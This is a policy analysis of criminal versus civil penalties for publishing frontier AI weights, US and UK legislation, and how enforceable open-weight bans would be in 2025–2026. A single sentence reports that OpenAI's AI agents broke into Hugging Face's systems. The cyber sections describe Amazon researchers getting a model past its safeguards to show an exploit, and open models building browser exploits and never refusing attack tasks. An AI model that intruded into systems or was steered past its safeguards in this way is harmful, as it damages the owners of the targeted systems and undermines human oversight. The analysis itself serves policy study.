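MIRI was asking for far more, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They outlined a path on which the United States and China would start with small steps, such as a joint declaration on responsible AI development. In a second stage, the two countries would notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems, but would not have to share the weights.

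## Prison or fines: the choice of penalty and the Senate bills of 2025

MIRI's draft treaty leaves penalties to each country, so a legislature that adopted it, or any other limit on publishing weights, would have to decide how to punish violations. In 2025 Josh Hawley, the Republican who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced two bills in the US Senate with very different penalties. The January bill would have allowed prison for people who moved AI technology between the United States and China. The September bill, written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, relied on fines of at least $1 million a day.

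### How criminal and civil penalties differ

The table describes the usual position in the United States.

| | Criminal | Civil |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Intent | Usually required | Often not required |
| Who brings the case | Prosecutors | Government agencies, sometimes victims |
| Who can face it | Companies and people, but only people can go to prison | Companies and people |
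| Effect on someone with no money | Prison still works | Very little |

The standard of proof matters less when a company publishes a model under its own name, since nobody will dispute who did it, than when the government has to identify an anonymous leaker or show that a training run passed a compute threshold the developer denies passing.

Requiring proof of intent protects people who make honest mistakes. American export law, for example, reserves prison for those who act "willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing that they were breaking the law. A developer that miscounted its training compute and published the weights in good faith could owe a civil penalty but would probably not be guilty of a crime.

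Prison also punishes the people who decide to release the weights, whereas a company can often reimburse an executive for a fine. But a criminal law has to specify which employees are responsible for a release that dozens of them worked on.

Neither prison nor fines can undo the publication of model weights. Daily fines work well against a factory that pollutes a river, because the owner can end them by stopping the pollution. A company that has published a model can delete its own copy, but not the copies other people have downloaded. The penalty therefore has to deter the company beforehand, or a court has to order it not to publish. Courts can jail people who defy such an order, but the government must first learn that a release is coming.

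### A worked example of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people weigh up a crime much as they weigh up other risky decisions. On that view, a penalty deters someone from publishing weights if

chance of paying × size of penalty > gain from the release.

The figures below are invented. They assume either a $100 million fine for everyone or five years in prison for the person responsible. A criminal conviction is less likely than a fine because prosecutors have more to prove.

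| | Large company | Start-up | Anonymous leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $50 million | $10 million for the founders | Worth $50,000 to the leaker |
| Money available to pay | Over $100 million | $5 million | $20,000 |
| Chance of a fine | 95% | 90% | 2% |
| Expected fine | $95 million | $4.5 million | $400 |
| Chance of conviction | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Expected prison time | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 18 days |

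The $100 million fine easily deters large companies. It doesn't deter start-ups, whose founders can lose the company but usually keep their own savings, and it hardly affects leakers. Raising the fine to $1 billion would make no difference to either group, because neither could pay $100 million.

The threat of prison would probably stop the start-up's founders. It is less of a deterrent to the leaker, whose 1% chance of conviction makes the expected sentence 18 days. Increasing the maximum to 20 years would raise that to about ten weeks. Better records of who copied the file might raise the chance of conviction to 20%, and the expected sentence to a year without a longer maximum. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, which is another reason to focus on security.

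A fine can deter a release without being large enough to pay for the damage. If a company stood to gain $50 million by publishing a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be $1 billion. A $100 million fine would be enough to deter a company that weighed the fine against its gain. If the company published anyway and the harm occurred, the fine would cover a ten-thousandth of the loss.

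Some people don't weigh the likely penalty against what they stand to gain. Philip Zimmermann gave PGP away because he believed people should have it, and someone who leaks weights on principle might accept a risk that would deter someone who wanted money.

### Hawley's bill on China

Senator Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321) on 29 January 2025, just after DeepSeek's cheap models had sent American technology shares down. His office wrote in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* that he wanted to cut China off "from American ingenuity". The bill was about rivalry with China and had little to do with AI safety, but it came closer than most safety proposals to making it a crime for ordinary people to share weights.

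Section 3(a) bans "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, and section 3(b) bans exports to China. The bill defines the banned items as "technology or intellectual property that could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and its definition of technology includes software. The bill has no compute threshold or capability test, so it covers small models as well as large ones.

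The bill applies the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which are up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Critics warned that an American who downloaded DeepSeek's weights could get 20 years in prison, a figure that appears in the 2018 act but not in the bill.

The critics' reading was plausible, but only a person who broke the ban "willfully" would face prison, so someone who had never heard of the law would risk only the civil penalty. That penalty could still be serious. The 2018 act sets the maximum at $300,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

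It is also unclear when a download is an import, because the bill defines "export" but not "importation". Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face, an American company, may not have imported anything if the server is in Virginia, though whoever first put the copy there probably would have. The bill does not ban possession, and its import ban would begin 180 days after it became law, so anyone who wanted DeepSeek's weights would have about six months to get them lawfully.

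The export ban could have affected American open-weight developers more. When Meta puts a model online, people in China can download it too, and if that counts as an export, Meta could not have published any version of Llama under the ban. Blocking Chinese internet addresses might have helped Meta's defence, though it would not have stopped others from passing the file on. The Commerce Department would have had 90 days to write the detailed rules, and it might have exempted published software, as existing export rules generally do, but the bill did not require it to.

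Section 4 forbids Americans and permanent residents to work on AI in China or with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies, and to transfer information about AI research directly to or from China. Organisations could be fined up to $100 million and individuals up to $1 million, and both would lose federal grants for five years. The section sets no prison term, but it adds the offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" for which the United States can deport a foreign citizen. A permanent resident at an American university could therefore be deported over a joint project with colleagues in Beijing.

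The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. By July 2026 the bill had no cosponsors and had not advanced, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker (AIP's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*), and LegiScan listed no amendments.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), introduced on 29 September, is much closer to what safety groups had been asking for. It would have the Department of Energy test every AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of control and use as a weapon. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy the system until they complied.

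Under the bill, to deploy a system means to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" it outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". This clearly covers models that anyone can download, but it may not cover hosted models, which arguably never leave the developer's custody.

S. 2938 does not ban open release or require a permit for it. A developer that took part in the tests and gave the department everything it asked for could publish the weights even if the results were alarming, because the bill gives officials no power to block publication. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including "licensing requirements", so a permit system might have followed. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

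#### A million dollars a day

A developer that broke these rules would be "fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation". The bill includes no prison term and no test of intent, so the fine would probably be a civil penalty, although the text doesn't use that term. The bill sets no maximum fine and does not specify who would impose it.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the figure high enough to hurt even the largest companies. Whether it would depends on how many days of violation a court counts. Suppose the large company in the example refuses to take part, publishes its weights and joins the programme a month later. At the minimum rate, its expected fine for about 30 days of violation is 0.95 × $30 million, or $28.5 million, well below its $50 million gain. The violation would have to last 53 days before the expected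 fine exceeded the gain. If a court treated the release as a one-day violation, the company would owe very little for the release itself.

The start-up would run out of money on the fifth day. A flat minimum daily fine is hardest on the developers least able to pay it, and a small developer could argue that it was unconstitutionally excessive.

An anonymous leaker might escape any penalty. The ban on deployment applies to "an action taken by" a developer, which the bill defines as someone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system. This could include an employee who helped write the code, and perhaps someone who heavily fine-tuned the model. A hacker who stole the weights and posted them unchanged, or a person who hosted a mirror, would not clearly fit the definition.

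The well-known open models of the time, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, also fell below the threshold. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro is below it by active parameters and above it by total parameters, and the bill has no rule for which count to use. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still there in June 2026, according to the tracking site LegisLetter (*S. 2938*). It had two cosponsors, one from each party.

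### Criminal laws on exports and nuclear secrets

Lawmakers who want prison sentences can point to existing crimes that involve sharing technology. The closest American example is export law. A person who secretly sends controlled software to a Chinese company can go to prison, but the rules mostly don't cover software that its maker has published for everyone, including people in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of weights from closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open weights, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply.

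The law on nuclear secrets is harsher. Under the Atomic Energy Act, someone who passes on secret weapons data with intent to injure the United States or help another country can get life in prison. Someone who only has reason to believe the data will be used that way can get up to ten years. Hardly any company publishes weights to hurt its own country. The "reason to believe" test would be more dangerous for publishers if Congress copied it, because a company that lets the whole world download a strong model has good reason to believe that some foreign government will benefit.

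### Britain's offence for AI tools that make abuse images

Britain has gone further than either Senate bill by making it a crime to supply certain AI models. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", which covers weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

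Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, UK law banned child sexual abuse images, including those made by AI, but not the models used to make them. In its factsheet on the Act, the government says offenders fine-tune ordinary image models on abuse material or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page that linked to models based on 128 named victims.

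The offence depends on what the model is for. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models others misuse. A comparable law on biological weapons would apply to someone who adapted an open model to help build such a weapon and passed the adapted model on, but not to the company that published the original. Advocates of a publication ban most want to prevent that original release.

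Some of the drafting would still be useful in a law on frontier weights:

- A person who had no idea what the file was, and no reason to suspect, has a defence, but must prove it.
- A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it didn't know what it was hosting and removes the model promptly once it does.
- Directors and managers are guilty along with their company if they consented to the offence or connived at it.
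- The law covers British nationals and companies abroad.

The website rule is a sensible way to deal with mirrors. It lets a site like Hugging Face operate without examining every upload, but makes the site responsible once it learns what a file is.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April, but most of it takes effect only on dates that ministers choose. Some provisions began on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). In late August the official legislation website still marked section 72, "Child sexual abuse image-generators", as not yet in force. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on separate offences for "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images.

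The United States might have trouble copying the ban on possession. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes an October 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects privately keeping AI-generated abuse images at home if the images show no real person. The ruling is narrow and covers images, not the tools that make them. But if the government can't always punish someone for keeping those images, it would probably struggle to punish someone for keeping a general-purpose model with thousands of harmless uses.

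### The penalties side by side

| Law or proposal | What could lead to punishment | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's plan, 2024 | Publishing powerful models' weights, if Congress outlawed it | Prison, length not given |
| Center for AI Policy's bill, 2024 | Knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, among others | 25 years |
| S. 321, 2025 | Wilfully importing AI technology from China or exporting it there | 20 years |
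| S. 2938, 2025 | Deploying a model without taking part in federal tests | At least $1 million a day |
| US export law | Wilfully exporting controlled items without permission | 20 years |
| Atomic Energy Act | Passing on nuclear weapons secrets to harm the United States | Life |
| British offence, not in force in August 2026 | Making, keeping or supplying a model adapted for abuse images | 5 years |

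A 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also has a maximum prison sentence of 20 years. All of these penalties are maximums except the daily fine in S. 2938, and judges often impose much shorter sentences than the maximum.

### The case for prison

People who favour criminal penalties point out that nobody can undo a release. If a company publishes a model that helps someone start an epidemic, no fine will compensate the victims, and the company may no longer exist. A rich company might also treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but its executives are much less likely to see five years in prison that way.

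Supporters of civil penalties can answer that the fine is too small, and that a large enough one would deter any company with assets to lose. The worked example supports this for large companies, but not for the start-up or the leaker. Before a start-up trains a large model, a regulator could require it to buy insurance, as the Center for AI Policy's bill allowed, or to deposit money. A company that couldn't find an insurer would then be refused a permit, without anyone going to prison. This wouldn't stop leakers, because they don't apply for permits.

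The case for a criminal law is strongest for leakers, but many of them can already be sent to prison under existing American law, for example for breaking into a company's computers or stealing its trade secrets for another firm's benefit. A new offence would add most in cases those laws cover badly, such as when someone finds leaked weights online and sets up a mirror.

A criminal investigation also gives the police powers that an ordinary regulator lacks, such as searching a house, arresting a suspect or requesting extradition. When the uploader is anonymous, these powers may be more useful than the sentence itself.

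### The case against prison

A criminal law must state clearly what it forbids, and American courts can strike down one that doesn't. Frontier AI is poorly suited to such a law because experts disagree about where the danger begins and even about how to count compute. It would be hard to justify making a developer's freedom depend on whether a court counts all of V4-Pro's parameters or only the active ones. S. 321 is worse in this respect because its definition of AI ends with any "automated system, software, or process that uses computation" to do such things as make or aid decisions, which covers even a payroll spreadsheet.

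Congress can write a better definition, and a developer unsure about a model can ask the regulator before publishing it. The requirement of wilfulness also protects people who misunderstand the rules, but it does so by making convictions harder. A vague law with a strict intent test may therefore frighten careful people while rarely convicting anyone.

Opponents worry most about deterring careful people. A university's lawyers will tell a researcher not to publish because of the maximum sentence, even if a prosecution is very unlikely. Some of the lost work would be safety research, much of which needs open weights. Exemptions don't help every researcher equally. The British act lets ministers authorise chosen organisations to hold illegal image models and test what they can do, but an established charity is more likely to benefit from this than a student who has noticed a problem.

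Prosecutors also choose whom to charge. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which was meant to catch economic spies but also led to charges against academics over undisclosed ties to China. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. S. 321 would have given prosecutors much broader grounds for such cases. If publishing weights were a crime, an administration could prosecute a company it disliked and leave a friendly one alone.

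Agencies can also be selective with fines, whereas a criminal defendant gets a jury and the benefit of the doubt. In this respect, prison is arguably the safer power to give a hostile government because it is harder to use. This protection is limited, however, since Zimmermann spent about three years under investigation without ever being charged.

Reserving prison for people who defy a direct order could meet several of these objections. The regulator would order a developer not to publish a particular model, the developer could challenge the order in court, and only then would publication become a crime. Gladstone's proposed felony for defying a stop order was similar. A developer who had received such an order could not plausibly call the law vague. But the regulator would need to learn of each planned release in time to act, and it could not send an order to a leaker it couldn't identify.

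## Could a ban be enforced? Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American publication ban would not bind. To restrict these models, the US government would have to pressure others, such as the sites that host the files, the data centres that run the models and the sellers of AI chips.

### Who publishes the strongest open weights

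Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, began offering its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and no open-weight model had come so close to the top before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

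In June, the leading open-weight models on the same index came from Moonshot's Chinese competitors Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek, and from Moonshot itself (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

Two government bodies and the research group Epoch AI have estimated how far open models trail closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives one in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its newest estimates.

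| Measured by | Date | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its July figure suggested that open models were catching up. Epoch AI uses different tests, and its October figure does not show clearly whether the gap is still shrinking. None of the organizations in the table had yet tested Kimi K3.1 Pro.

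Test scores may also overstate open models' abilities. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores. CAISI found some support for this. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test, which developers could not have trained their models on, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

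Hugging Face is an American company, and CAISI downloaded its copy of GLM-5.2 there. But Chinese developers commonly also post their models on ModelScope, a similar site run by the Chinese company Alibaba. If the US government made Hugging Face delete one of these models, anyone could still download an official copy from ModelScope.

### What recent models add to cyber and biological risk

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The network had no active defenders, so this result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

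The open models were also cheaper to use. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

CAISI tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, Opus 4.8 earned 38% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, earned 57%. A marginal-risk analysis based on these scores alone could understate what GLM-5.2 adds, because CAISI ran the closed models without their external filters, which an ordinary customer can't switch off. When CAISI tried ten of the same tasks on the public version of GLM-5.2, the model never refused. An attacker may therefore get more practical help from GLM-5.2 than from the stronger closed models.

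Epoch AI found a more specific danger in October. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, used Firefox security fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Each attack would have needed only one click from the victim. Firefox is open-source, so people can read a fix before the update reaches users. Skilled hackers already worked backwards from fixes in this way, so the model mostly makes such attacks faster and cheaper to build.

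Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit this kind of risk by removing material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%, and the published version solved 81%. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth.

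The evidence on biological risk is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, or whether they would help someone who already had a search engine. The result is evidence of weak safeguards, which users of an open model can remove anyway. It provides little evidence of how much GLM-5.2 would help anyone build a biological weapon.

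Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

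### Copying and running a large model

A model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. If each takes 4 bits, a common way of compressing weights, the file size is

(1.6 × 10¹²) × 4 ÷ 8 = 8 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 0.8 terabytes.

That fits on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have, copying takes

(6.4 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (10⁹ bits per second) = 6,400 seconds,

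or about 1 hour and 47 minutes. At a tenth of that speed it takes about 18 hours. At the faster speed, if everyone with a copy kept sending it to one new person after another, the number of copies would double every 1 hour and 47 minutes. One copy would become more than 1,000 in about 18 hours (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A regulator that learned of a release the next morning would probably be too late.

Running the model is harder, because all the weights must be in fast memory for it to work quickly. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Six could barely hold a 0.8-terabyte file, and a standard server with eight would leave room for the model's working data. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, but people can rent one by the hour. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nearly three trillion parameters, needs about 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it would need either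 a larger server or two of these.

Someone without AI chips could still run the smaller model slowly. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, the computer has to read about 24.5 gigabytes from memory per token. An ordinary server with a terabyte of memory and a memory bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second could produce at most about 12 tokens per second. At that speed, ten million tokens would take more than nine days. This is too slow for a company serving many customers, but it might be fast enough for a criminal willing to wait.

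Most users don't need the weights file. The day after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Willison found nine companies offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. Most charged less than a third of the price of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card lag the best models by a year or less. A rule that relied on the cost of hardware to limit access to an ability would therefore lose much of its effect within about a year.

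### Where a government could intervene

The best place to stop a release is at the developer, because nobody else has the file yet. Congress could pass a law that lets the government order American companies to keep their weights private, but the government has only indirect influence over Chinese developers. It could add them to the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get permission before selling to them. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October, the administration had still not listed the main open-weight developers, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to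 buy chips, but would not make it illegal for Americans to download its models.

Hosting sites can delete a model, but this would stop few determined users, as with the DVD-decryption program DeCSS. A removal order would work best in the first hours, before other people had copied the model to other sites.

Cloud companies could do more to enforce a ban, because frontier models need so much memory. A government could require them to check customers' identities, or forbid them to offer a particular model. Such rules would affect the nine companies selling access to GLM-5.2 more than someone who rents a bare server and loads the weights privately. They also wouldn't apply to data centres in countries without them. So far the US government has mainly restricted its own use of AI. In October it ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry complained that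 this abused the idea of national security (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

Chip supply matters more for training models than for running them. Governments can't realistically keep a single eight-chip server from everyone who might want one, since companies around the world already own them, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners outside China. Engineers in China described the chips of Huawei, the country's main supplier, as about two generations behind.

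On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this arrangement. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires permission for sales to five more countries. The rule aims to limit remote use of advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next large model may slip from November into 2027 and that Moonshot may take at least a year between major models instead of six months. The article is weak evidence because it names no source for either claim.

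Rivals can train on the outputs of American models, so American developers have some control over those rivals' progress. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that outsiders had tried to do this on an industrial scale. The company responded by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese developers rely heavily on such outputs, restricting access to them could widen the gap without any law on weights.

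*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the legal argument that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right points. Chips are the most promising point, because a data centre full of them is much harder to copy or hide than a file.

### Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading American model offline just as a Chinese company published a strong one. The dates come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from CAISI and Willison.

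| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switches both off for everyone |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them |
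| 26 June | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m., and it took effect immediately. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

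The government had acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. All the models it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the government had eased the controls, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

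The timing of the Chinese release was probably a coincidence, since Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the directive. CAISI judged the model's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was not an equal replacement.

The episode is still a useful test of what a government can control. Washington cut off worldwide access to a hosted model within hours, and Anthropic could later repair the safeguard and switch the model back on. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had about three days to copy them before the directive arrived. A single gigabit connection could have sent out 40 copies of the 0.8-terabyte file in that time, and neither a directive nor a new filter could have changed those copies.

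Neither Z.ai nor its users needed the US government's permission for GLM-5.2, and the government didn't try to have the model withdrawn. CAISI tested it and published the results on 8 July. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk doesn't cover open models.

Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a clear and fair legal process, but warned that recalling models over one narrow bypass of their safeguards would stop nearly all new releases. An open-weight model would do even worse by that standard, because users can remove its safeguards altogether.

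### Would a national ban still help?

Opponents say an American ban would mainly restrict American developers. The evidence for this is much stronger than it was in 2024, when Meta still published the leading open models. A ban passed in early 2026 would have left GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone outside the United States, including attackers. It would also have removed American alternatives for governments and companies that want a model nobody can switch off. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the Fable 5 directive already gave other countries a reason to rely on open models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

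The most capable models are still American and closed. If one of their owners published the weights, everyone else would get abilities that Chinese open models might not reach for another four to seven months. An American ban would prevent that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep their best models private, so the ban would guard against one of them changing its policy. A ban with a threshold just above the best available open model would give most of this protection and restrict American open-weight developers much less than a broader ban, though the regulator would have to keep raising the threshold.

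#### How much delay a ban could buy

Some advocates accept that a ban wouldn't stop every release but think it would gain time, because only a few companies can train frontier models. The delay would last until a developer not covered by the ban published a comparable model. If three companies planned to publish equally capable models in June, September and December, stopping the first would delay public access by three months, and stopping the first two would delay it by six. Stopping only the second would cause no delay, because the first company's model would already be public.

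On current evidence, stopping only American companies from publishing weights would rarely delay the release of open models at a given level of capability, because Chinese companies usually publish first. Stopping one Chinese company might not help either. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on a test of software attacks, more than its own Kimi K3.1 Pro. Delay is therefore a stronger argument for chip controls, which slow several Chinese developers at once. Those developers may also be slowed by funding difficulties, which Interconnects expected to begin as early as late 2026 and to affect their models three to nine months later.

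Delay is useful if defenders use it to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. A few months is long enough to fix many flaws in a browser, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment. The Firefox result also suggests that attackers can exploit even the short wait between a fix and its delivery. Chip controls have a drawback that grows with time, because they give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips and cheaper training methods.

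#### Whether China would restrict its own models

The remaining view is that a ban can work only if China joins it. The Chinese government has given mixed signals. In July, President Xi Jinping called on people to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", as Webster (2026) reports in Tech Policy Press. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told the Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to close their models.

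On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access through an API. If posting weights on a foreign site counts as deployment, China would have a legal tool much like the one American safety groups have asked for, since developers could still sell access to a hosted model. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the strictest part of the draft would prohibit exporting only the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, while companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. The proposal did not stop the next major release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published less than three weeks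 later.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to keep weights available. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, points out that open weights let Chinese officials, banks and soldiers run models offline on secret data, without a foreign supplier who could cut them off. The government could keep that benefit by giving the weights only to approved Chinese users, but each additional user would make a leak more likely.

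A ban could hardly keep the strongest open models off the internet without China's cooperation. China might restrict releases without a treaty, to protect its own technology or security. Such a policy would be less dependable than an agreement, because China could drop it as soon as open releases became more useful than secrecy. Even a firm agreement between the United States and China would leave developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, free to publish whatever models they could train.

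## The bills of 2026 and the renewed fight over open weights

Between June and December 2026, members of Congress worked on at least six proposals to regulate frontier models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval to publish the weights of a large American model, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar probably would too. The other proposals mostly leave the decision to the developer, although several would let officials block a release.

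If officials do nothing, the weights stay private under a permit requirement, but the developer can publish them under a power to block.

### An audit bill and an open letter

On 4 June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft appeared days after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. A review on the forum LessWrong, *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, described it as the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

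This draft would not require developers to get permission to publish weights. Licensed private auditors would check a company's safety measures, but no official would then have to approve the release. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the sponsors define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Applying such a standard could still be awkward for open-weight developers, because the auditor would have to decide how much credit to give safeguards that anyone can remove.

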